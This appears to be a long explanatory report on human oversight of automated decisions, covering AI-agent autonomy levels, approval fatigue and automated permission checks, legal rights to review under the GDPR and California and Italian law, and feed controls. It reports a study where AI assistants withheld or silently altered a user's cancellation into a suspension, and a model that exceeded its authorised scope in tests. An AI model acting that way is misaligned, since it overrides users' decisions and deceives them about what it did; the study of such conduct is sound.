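Suppose the association now has an AI agent order parts, book contractors and write to tenants. The agent may take 50 steps to arrange one repair, and the designer has to decide which steps should involve a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without the user's involvement, and describes five levels according to the user's role.

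| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work, edit what the agent produces and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential actions and help when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watch the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

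Someone who wants to take a decision back may lose the most between levels 2 and 3. A level 3 user may be unable to take over the work herself and can only ask the agent to do it differently.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

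Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or deploying it in a new setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone and then add human help in stages until it succeeded. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the test may not separate autonomy from capability. An agent that fails alone through incompetence would get a low level even if nothing in its design makes it consult anyone.

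**Approval points.** Control at level 4 depends on users' approvals, and Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without properly reviewing them. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

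Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue would explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. Part of the decline could also be because people who click without reading may get through more requests.

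Anthropic used the results to support a new default, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent asks the user for approval again, an example of a return trigger. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, because customers want fewer interruptions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through.

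Approvals should therefore be few, and come where the person has something to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Approvals are also useful at the point where advice turns into action. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among AI advisers for hypothetical tasks. Participants chose no adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. The repair officer could approve the plan for each repair, any cost above £300 and the letter to the tenant, and leave the other steps to the agent.

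Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The association could let its agent see the repair diary but not the rent accounts, and block it from spending more than £300 on its own. Unlike an approval, such a limit works even when nobody is paying attention. But it needs upkeep because, as Anthropic notes, somebody has to configure each new capability.

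People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

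Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but no longer check every action. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). But people who approve fewer actions in advance also have more actions left to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. To interrupt the repair agent usefully, an officer needs to see what it has already done and what it is about to do.

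**Reversible actions.** An interruption comes too late if nobody can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified these actions, often without information about the wider system. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. The association could reduce that number by holding each letter for half an hour before sending it and by booking contractors who allow free cancellation.

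All these controls depend on the agent staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably do so in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

### Changing an earlier instruction

People may also want to reverse their own earlier decisions, and an assistant that remembers their past choices may use them to resist or alter a new instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six language models in a conversation with a founder about taking his company public. At the end, he decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of the 90 responses carried out his decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan.

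Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people and a scripted assistant. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and wrote a letter with the assistant to win over other investors. When the main investor pulled out most of its money, the participants all chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The table shows what people in four of the six groups did.

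| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Wrote a suspension without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |

In the second group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that kept the investment pending. They rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 said they still wanted to cancel, and 34 said they wanted to suspend. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds for other reasons, since 43% of the people with an obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. Yang asked about people's wishes only after they had acted, so the experiment can't show whether they noticed the switch.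 They also had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter themselves.

Yang recommends that when a draft departs from the user's decision in an important way, the assistant say so outside the document and get the user's explicit approval. If an officer changes a repair from a new boiler to a new valve, and the assistant's letter still promises a boiler, the assistant should point this out in a notice beside the letter. However, fewer people finished the task even when the assistant only asked whether they wanted its view, though some of the drop may be due to an extra step they had to take to get a draft. Yang would save such questions for decisions with high enough stakes.

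### Green's case against relying on oversight

A human check can do harm if people assume it works. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. The policies rely on people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and override them well, but Green concludes from the evidence that people mostly can't. A rule that requires oversight then lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. Such a rule also shifts responsibility from the agency's leaders and the algorithm's makers to front-line staff.

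Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the decision is suitable for one and that its proposed form of oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review the case.

Critics can reply that experiments exaggerate how badly people do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Three others, which gave experts a task that matched their real work, found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks.

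That set of studies is small, and later experiments have had mixed results. The pathologists' shift towards the AI's figures supports Green, although Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied on it less. Anthropic's testers did much worse than Green's argument requires, but they weren't protecting their own work.

The child-welfare screeners show that oversight can succeed in a real workplace. Such cases are compatible with Green's argument, because he mainly objects to rules that assume oversight works without testing whether it does. An agency can answer much of that objection by testing its reviewers and publishing the results.

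Human judgement is also valuable because an officer can answer for the decision. That may be reason enough to involve her, but it doesn't justify the association in treating her as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

### An audit with planted errors

The association can test whether an officer protects tenants by deliberately giving her some wrong marks. It takes 200 old requests for which experts have agreed on the right priority, updates the names and dates, gives 20 of them a wrong mark, and mixes all 200 into her normal work. She knows that the association runs audits but not which requests belong to one, and no tenant's repair depends on her answers.

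Suppose she changes 14 marks. Eight of the changes correct a planted error, and six replace a sound mark with a wrong one.

| Software's mark | Requests | Marks she changed | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Right | 180 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 14 | 20 | 18 |

The number of errors falls only from 20 to 18, so her override rate of 7% doesn't prove that she thinks for herself, though a manager might think it does.

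The result could be worse in ordinary work. She caught 40% of the errors but made 3.3% of the correct marks wrong. If the software is usually wrong in only 2% of cases, 1,000 requests contain 20 errors. At the same rates, she would correct 8 of them and introduce about 33 new ones, raising the total to about 45. Her review reduces the number of errors only if the software gets more than about one request in 13 wrong. The association needs to know the software's error rate in ordinary work before it can judge whether her review helps.

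Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. If the eight errors she corrected were missed emergencies and her six mistakes each led to an unnecessary £80 visit, she prevented eight dangerous delays at a cost of £480. Most people would consider that worthwhile, even if the total number of errors had gone up.

Twenty planted errors are too few to measure one officer's detection rate precisely. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the association should repeat the audit or combine results from several officers. It should also have other officers judge the same requests without seeing any marks. If they made only 15 errors, the officers would be doing better without the software than with it.

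The association can use the 12 errors she missed to decide what to change. If nothing on her screen revealed the mistake, she needs better evidence. If she never opened the tenant's message, she may have too many requests to review. If she first chose the right priority and then switched to the software's, she may have trusted it too much or feared the blame for disagreeing. The association can change one of these things and repeat the audit with new requests. If she still misses too many serious errors after several attempts, the association should take those requests away from the software or fix the software, and stop telling tenants that an officer's check protects them.

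## Getting a human to review an automated decision

A housing association can test its officers and redesign their screens, but a tenant whose boiler repair the software marked as routine has to rely on her legal rights. The most useful of these is human review, in which someone with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it. To get a review, she has to find out that a system was used, obtain the data it used and the reasons for the decision, ask for a person to reconsider it, and make her case. If that fails, she can go to a regulator or a court.

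Suppose a bank refuses a woman a €5,000 loan after software gives her a low score, and a loan officer signs the letter. How far the law helps her depends on where she lives, what the decision concerns and, above all, how much a human took part in it. She has some rights only if the law treats the software, rather than the officer, as having made the decision.

### Legal tests of who decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal normally has such an effect. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if they explicitly consent.

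European regulators' guidance counts human involvement only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each automated decision. The review by the college tutor who pressed "accept all" every Monday would probably fail this test. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

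The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency could argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, so the applicant can then use her Article 22 rights against the agency.

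The court did not define "draws strongly". According to the court that referred the German case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that refuses 70% of people with low scores is harder to classify, because it might have refused many of them anyway. Comparing officers' decisions with and without the score would provide good evidence, but an applicant cannot make that comparison.

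Other laws set the line elsewhere. The table starts with those that require the least human involvement to take a decision outside their scope.

| Law | The decision is covered if |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It is solely automated, which includes a score that others draw strongly on |
| UK data protection law | No human was meaningfully involved |
| California's privacy rules | No human who understood the output, considered other relevant information and could change the decision was involved |
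| California's SB 947 | The employer relied solely or primarily on the system to discipline or dismiss someone |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation decided on the basis of output from a high-risk system |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A system took or supported a decision about someone who works through a platform |

The first three laws mostly concern delegated decisions, including those that people approve without thinking. The last three also cover nudged decisions, in which a person actually makes the choice. If a bank trains its loan officers to read each file, Article 22 may no longer apply to its refusals, but Article 86 still would.

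The UK moved away from the EU's approach when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone, so people have lost most of their grounds for arguing that software should not have made the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that automates a significant decision must still tell the person about it and let her comment, contest it and have a human intervene.

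### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The dispute is largely about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. EDRi's Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned in an interview (Vorniceanu, 2026) that a company could justify automation simply because it had designed its business to depend on automation. For example, a lender that promises an answer in 60 seconds could claim that no human could decide that quickly.

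Member states seemed to abandon the idea at first. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. But part of the idea returned in a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states. Like the present law, the draft's introductory text describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

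The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the main changes, so anyone whose case depends on necessity would need to read the position itself. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and only then can the two sides negotiate. For now, the existing Article 22 applies, as the court has interpreted it.

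### Finding out that a system was used

A refusal letter may not mention that software made the decision. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to tell people about solely automated decisions when it collects their data, but it usually does so in a privacy notice that few people read. Article 15 also gives applicants the right to find out from an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give its main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, whether software or a person made the decision.

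From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy rules must notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision, which means one about financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms such as delivery apps to tell workers which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and a worker in a country that misses the deadline may have trouble enforcing it against a private company.

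When software only advises, a bank may consider its officers the decision-makers and sincerely answer that it doesn't make automated decisions. The applicant should therefore ask whether any software produced a score, ranking or recommendation about her, not only whether "AI decided". She can also ask who supplied it and what the officer looked at besides the output. If the score came from a credit agency, she should send the agency the same questions.

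The EU's AI Act will eventually help with this by requiring organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants are generally high-risk. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The Council gave the postponement its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new date for these systems is 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

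### Getting the data and the reasons

Article 15 also entitles the applicant to a copy of her data. The organisation normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests, and it usually can't charge her. For solely automated decisions, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of which of her data the credit agency had used and how it had used them to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

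A company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. This is better than a flat refusal, but most people would find it a lot of trouble to pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

Companies may find it somewhat easier to refuse access requests. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under the Council's position, a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show that the requester intended abuse, for example by sending many near-identical requests just to cause harm. The Council's May draft also mentioned people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. An applicant who wants her data should ask once, say why she needs it and leave any demand for compensation out of the letter.

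Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than Article 15 in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a human took part. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. It is unclear whether the article applies yet. A lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter whose dates the EU changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It would be unwise to rely on the article before December 2027.

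### Recourse, and contesting the rule

The explanation the court suggested, of how different data would have changed the result, is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the whole model. It may also show recourse, a change the person could make to get a different result. Some counterfactuals are true but offer no recourse. For example, an applicant can't act on being told "We would have lent you the money if you were ten years younger."

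Suppose the bank calculates a score from income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and years at the current address:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years at address

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The applicant earns €30,000, owes €6,000 according to the bank's records, and moved house a year ago. Her score is 60 − 18 + 5 = 47, so she needs another 13 points.

| Change | New score | Result |
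|---|---|---|
| Earn €6,500 more | 60 | Loan |
| Repay €4,400 | 60.2 | Loan |
| Stay at the address for three more years | 62 | Loan |
| Repay €3,000 and stay one more year | 61 | Loan |
| Move to another city for a job that pays €8,000 more | 58 | Refusal |

The last row shows why advice about one factor at a time can mislead. The new job adds 16 points, but she loses the five she had for her year at the old address when she moves. The bank could also choose which changes to mention, and might suggest one that is hard for her to make, such as earning €6,500 more. Even if she repays the debt, the bank may have changed its formula by the time she applies again.

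Now suppose the €6,000 includes a €5,000 loan she repaid last year. Her correct score is 60 − 3 + 5 = 62, and the bank should have given her the new loan. Advice to repay €4,400 fits the formula but is useless to someone who owes only €1,000. She needs the bank to correct its records, which Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to demand, and then decide again.

She may also think that time at an address shouldn't count. Tenants move when landlords sell, which has little to do with whether they repay their debts. Recourse lets her adapt to the rule and get her loan by staying put for three years, but the bank will go on marking down other tenants for moving. To contest the rule, she has to know that the factor exists, how much it counts and what evidence the bank has for using it. The bank could give her a usable counterfactual about debt without mentioning her address, so she should ask both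 what would have changed the result and which factors counted against her.

### Asking for a person

If a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22 gives the person a right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The company normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her request. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant may need to look there for her right of appeal.

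Platform workers will have more specific rights. Under the directive, a human has to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can get the platform's reasons in writing and ask for a review, and the platform must give a substantiated reply within two weeks. These rights apply whether the system made the decision or only supported it. They don't cover a warehouse worker with an ordinary employer, even if her work is closely managed through software.

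California's privacy rules start with a right to opt out rather than a right to a review. A person can tell a business not to use automated technology for a significant decision about her, and the business must then decide without it or with real human involvement. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Some decisions about hiring, assigning work and pay are also exempt. The rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and much of the data that banks use falls under federal law instead.

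Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, notice automation bias, and override or stop them. It will apply to credit scoring and recruitment systems from December 2027. The duty is on developers, so an applicant can't use Article 14 to demand that a named person reopen her file.

None of these laws ensures that the reviewer will think independently, which fits Green's critique of human oversight. The applicant can ask the bank for a reviewer who had no part in the first decision, and ask that the reviewer read her evidence before seeing the score. The GDPR doesn't require the bank to agree to either request, but a refusal may help her later if she has to show that the review was a formality.

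### Putting one's case

A request that only calls the decision unfair gives a reviewer little to investigate. The applicant will do better to point to a wrong entry, a relevant fact that the software had no field for, or a rule that shouldn't apply to her. Each needs different evidence. She can prove that she repaid the old loan with a bank statement, but if she objects to the address rule, she is challenging how the bank lends and may need a more senior reviewer.

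A loan reviewer who has only the score and the data behind it will probably reach the same result, so the applicant should send her documents with the request, say exactly which result she wants, and ask for written reasons that address each point.

The right to contest a decision doesn't guarantee that the decision will change. Article 22 doesn't set a standard that the reviewer must apply or oblige the bank to lend to someone it considers a bad risk. If the bank corrects its record of her debt, recalculates her score as 62 and still refuses, it may have broken its own policy, but Article 22 alone may not get her the loan.

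### Escalating

A person who gets no proper answer under the GDPR can complain to the data protection regulator, go to court, or both. Complaining is free, and a court can award compensation for harm caused by a breach. Since June 2026, organisations in the UK have had to provide a complaints procedure and acknowledge complaints within 30 days. It makes sense to use that procedure before going to the Information Commissioner. Californians can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but they generally can't sue a business themselves for breaking the automated decision rules.

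Court cases are slow. The Uber drivers lost in the Amsterdam district court in March 2021 and won their appeal in April 2023. They also had the support of a union and a data rights organisation, which most people who are refused a loan do not have. Other laws may offer a quicker or stronger claim. Some time limits for discrimination and unfair dismissal claims are only a few months long, so it helps to check them before spending months on an access request.

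### One dismissal under California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. The act applies from 1 July 2027. Its text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

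Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses software that scores workers on how many parcels they scan. In August 2027, it records a packer as idle for six hours in one week and recommends dismissing her. Her scanner was broken, and she had been packing without it. Her manager clicks "approve" and calls her in.

She first has to show that the act applies. The software counts as an automated decision system because it produces a score and a recommendation that assist or replace a manager's judgement and materially affect her. A plain database of scans would not count. She is covered because she is an employee who has lost her job. The act wouldn't have helped if the software had only given her worse shifts, and it doesn't cover gig workers. It also doesn't apply if her union's contract clearly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

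The next issue is how far the company relied on the software. If the manager knew nothing about her except the recommendation, she can argue that the company relied solely on it, which the act forbids. If he also glanced at her file, the company may have relied primarily on it. As a National Law Review analysis points out, the act doesn't define "primarily relies", and courts will probably have to. An employer that never dismisses anyone with a good score might still claim that the score was just one of five factors.

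If the company relied primarily on the score, somebody had to corroborate it. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other information, such as evaluations, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. Because the reviewer can choose between these sources, they might open the scanner log, see the same six empty hours, and consider the output confirmed without asking the shift supervisor, who would have told them about the broken scanner. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the company may not use it for the decision.

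When the company tells the packer she has lost her job, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights. If she gets no notice, either the company denies relying primarily on the software or it has broken the act.

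She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. Earlier versions of the bill would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of data, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A description could still reveal the six idle hours, and she can respond with the scanner's repair ticket. But the act doesn't give her a right to a second review or oblige anyone to consider the ticket. The human check it requires happens before the decision, when she may not know there is anything to dispute.

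If the company won't listen, the packer can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate and order temporary relief to preserve the status quo. Once someone shows that the company used the software to decide, the company has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps the packer, who can't see what her manager looked at. However, the clause shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and then refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision". "Deactivation" appears to be left over from earlier versions, which covered it. A company could argue that the burden never shifts for dismissals, although the rest of the clause makes that reading unlikely.

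The remedies are the weakest part of the act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The packer can't sue on her own behalf, although an earlier version of the act would have let workers sue for damages. She may be able to use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for penalties on the state's behalf. A second article in the National Law Review treats this route as available, but notes that it doesn't provide lost wages or compensation for distress.

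If she earned $900 a week and takes ten weeks to find another job, she loses $9,000. A single $500 penalty under the Private Attorneys General Act would bring her $175, because the state keeps 65%. She might get three times that if a court counted the missing corroboration, notice and data description as separate violations. Most Californian employers can also dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the company could have a supervisor confirm the decision properly and dismiss her again. She may have a better claim on other grounds, for instance if the software penalised breaks she needed because of a disability.

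### Italy's alternative

Article 41 of Italy's Legislative Decree 179, in effect since 23 October 2026, makes dismissals without the required human involvement null and void, according to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026).

| | California's SB 947 | Italy's Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Discipline and dismissal | Hiring, changes to or termination of employment, discipline and performance assessments |
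| Human role | Corroborates an output the employer primarily relies on | Takes an effective and independent decision |
| Explanation on request | Description of the worker's own data | Reasons, the AI's contribution and the main parameters |
| Waiver | Possible through a union contract | Not possible, even with the worker's consent |
| Consequence of a breach | $500 civil penalty per violation | The decision is void |

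In Italy, the packer could argue that her dismissal had no legal effect, which should give her a much stronger claim to her job and lost pay. The risk of having to take workers back gives a large employer a reason to check carefully before dismissing them, whereas a $500 penalty might cost it less than an hour of a lawyer's time. The ban on waivers also matters because a person who needs a job may sign whatever the employer gives her.

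The Italian rule also has a large gap. It covers the final decision to hire someone but excludes recruitment and selection, even if software rejects a candidate at that stage. That candidate has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR instead. Courts will also have to decide what makes a human decision "independent". It is hard to predict whether they would accept the decisions of a manager who follows the software every time but writes his own paragraph about each worker.

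### How often people ask, and how often they succeed

Reliable figures on Article 22 reviews are scarce, partly because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many requests they receive or grant. The closest large set of figures comes from American health insurance, where insurers decide in advance whether to pay for treatment. They cover decisions by both software and people, so they only suggest what might happen with automated decisions alone.

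KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals by private Medicare insurers in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of them, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. This means that about 96 of every 1,000 refusals were fully or partly overturned on appeal.

The share of refusals that were wrong may be lower than four in five, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But if even a quarter of the 883 would have succeeded, about 220 people went without something they could have had, more than twice the number who won.

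Michigan offers a rare example of a state checking automated decisions whether or not people appealed. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency's software made fraud findings against thousands of claimants, in many cases without any human involvement. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Few systems are likely to be that bad, but an organisation that judged the software by the number of complaints would have missed most of the errors, which is another reason to check a random sample.

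## Regaining control of feeds and of whole systems

A right to have one decision reviewed is of little use to a man who has given up gambling but whose video app keeps showing him betting tips. In an hour of 20-second videos, the app makes 180 choices, none of which is worth a complaint on its own. He needs to change how it chooses videos. A teacher whose performance score comes from a faulty formula has a similar problem. Even if she gets her own score corrected, her employer will still use the formula on her colleagues, and on her again next year.

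The man can adjust his own feed alone, because platforms offer several ways to do it, but the teacher usually has to act with other people, because few employers will rewrite a formula for one member of staff.

### Buttons and topic settings

The weakest control is a button for rejecting a particular video. In 2022, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reported an audit of YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. According to Engadget, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Many participants felt that the controls changed nothing, which was nearly true of the last two. Blocking a channel may have worked better because it gives the software a definite rule, whereas a "dislike" doesn't specify what the viewer disliked.

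A newer test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on TikTok. It used software-controlled accounts that each watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. Over 200 videos, the topic made up between 38% and 44.5% of the feed. The researchers then copied the viewing history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a first trial with cooking, the topic filled 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching, 16% if it skipped the cooking videos, and 4.75% if it marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was about as low as for an account that had never shown interest in cooking.

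The full experiment had five runs for each topic. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts resumed watching it, while matching accounts kept rejecting it. In the table, a return means that the accounts that resumed watching then got significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
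|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call a topic's return to the feed a "relapse". The accounts had started watching every video on the topic again, and most people who did that would want to see more, so a relapse doesn't show that TikTok disregarded the earlier feedback. But someone who has given up gambling wants that decision to hold when they are tempted, and a button can't ensure this if the app weighs their feedback against whatever they watch next.

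He also has to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. He may press it less consistently than software does, so the 4.75% is probably close to the best he could hope for. The figures may also no longer hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that the findings of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

Topic settings give users more control than reacting to posts does, because users can say what they want to see. TikTok lets users filter out keywords, and Instagram has launched a page where people can choose topics for their feeds, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026). But a filter for "betting" would miss posts by a tipster who never uses the word.

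*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a more elaborate set of controls for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Ten people compared three versions. They used broad settings to give the feed a direction, actions on single posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. Extra controls didn't necessarily feel like extra work; being able to check what a setting had done and repair it mattered more. The study is too small to show how well the controls work in general, but the finding suggests that Instagram could easily improve its page by showing a preview of the feed before and after each change.

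### A feed without profiling

The man could also refuse to let the platform use his profile at all. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use, and any options for changing them. If there are several options, he must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control he can reach directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking happens.

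Neither article makes that option the default or requires it to be chronological. A platform could instead show everyone in the country the same popular videos, which might well include betting tips.

The articles also leave platforms room to offer the option in a way that few people will use. On Facebook and Instagram, the feed without profiling was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, objected that the option was hidden behind a logo and that choosing it removed direct access to features such as messages. In April 2025 the group and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch election that October.

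The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The court held that choosing a feed takes a deliberate act, so a user who only opens another section of the app hasn't chosen to switch back. It also held that having to choose again every time causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep users' choice when they moved around the app or reopened it, and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it was missing or hidden. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

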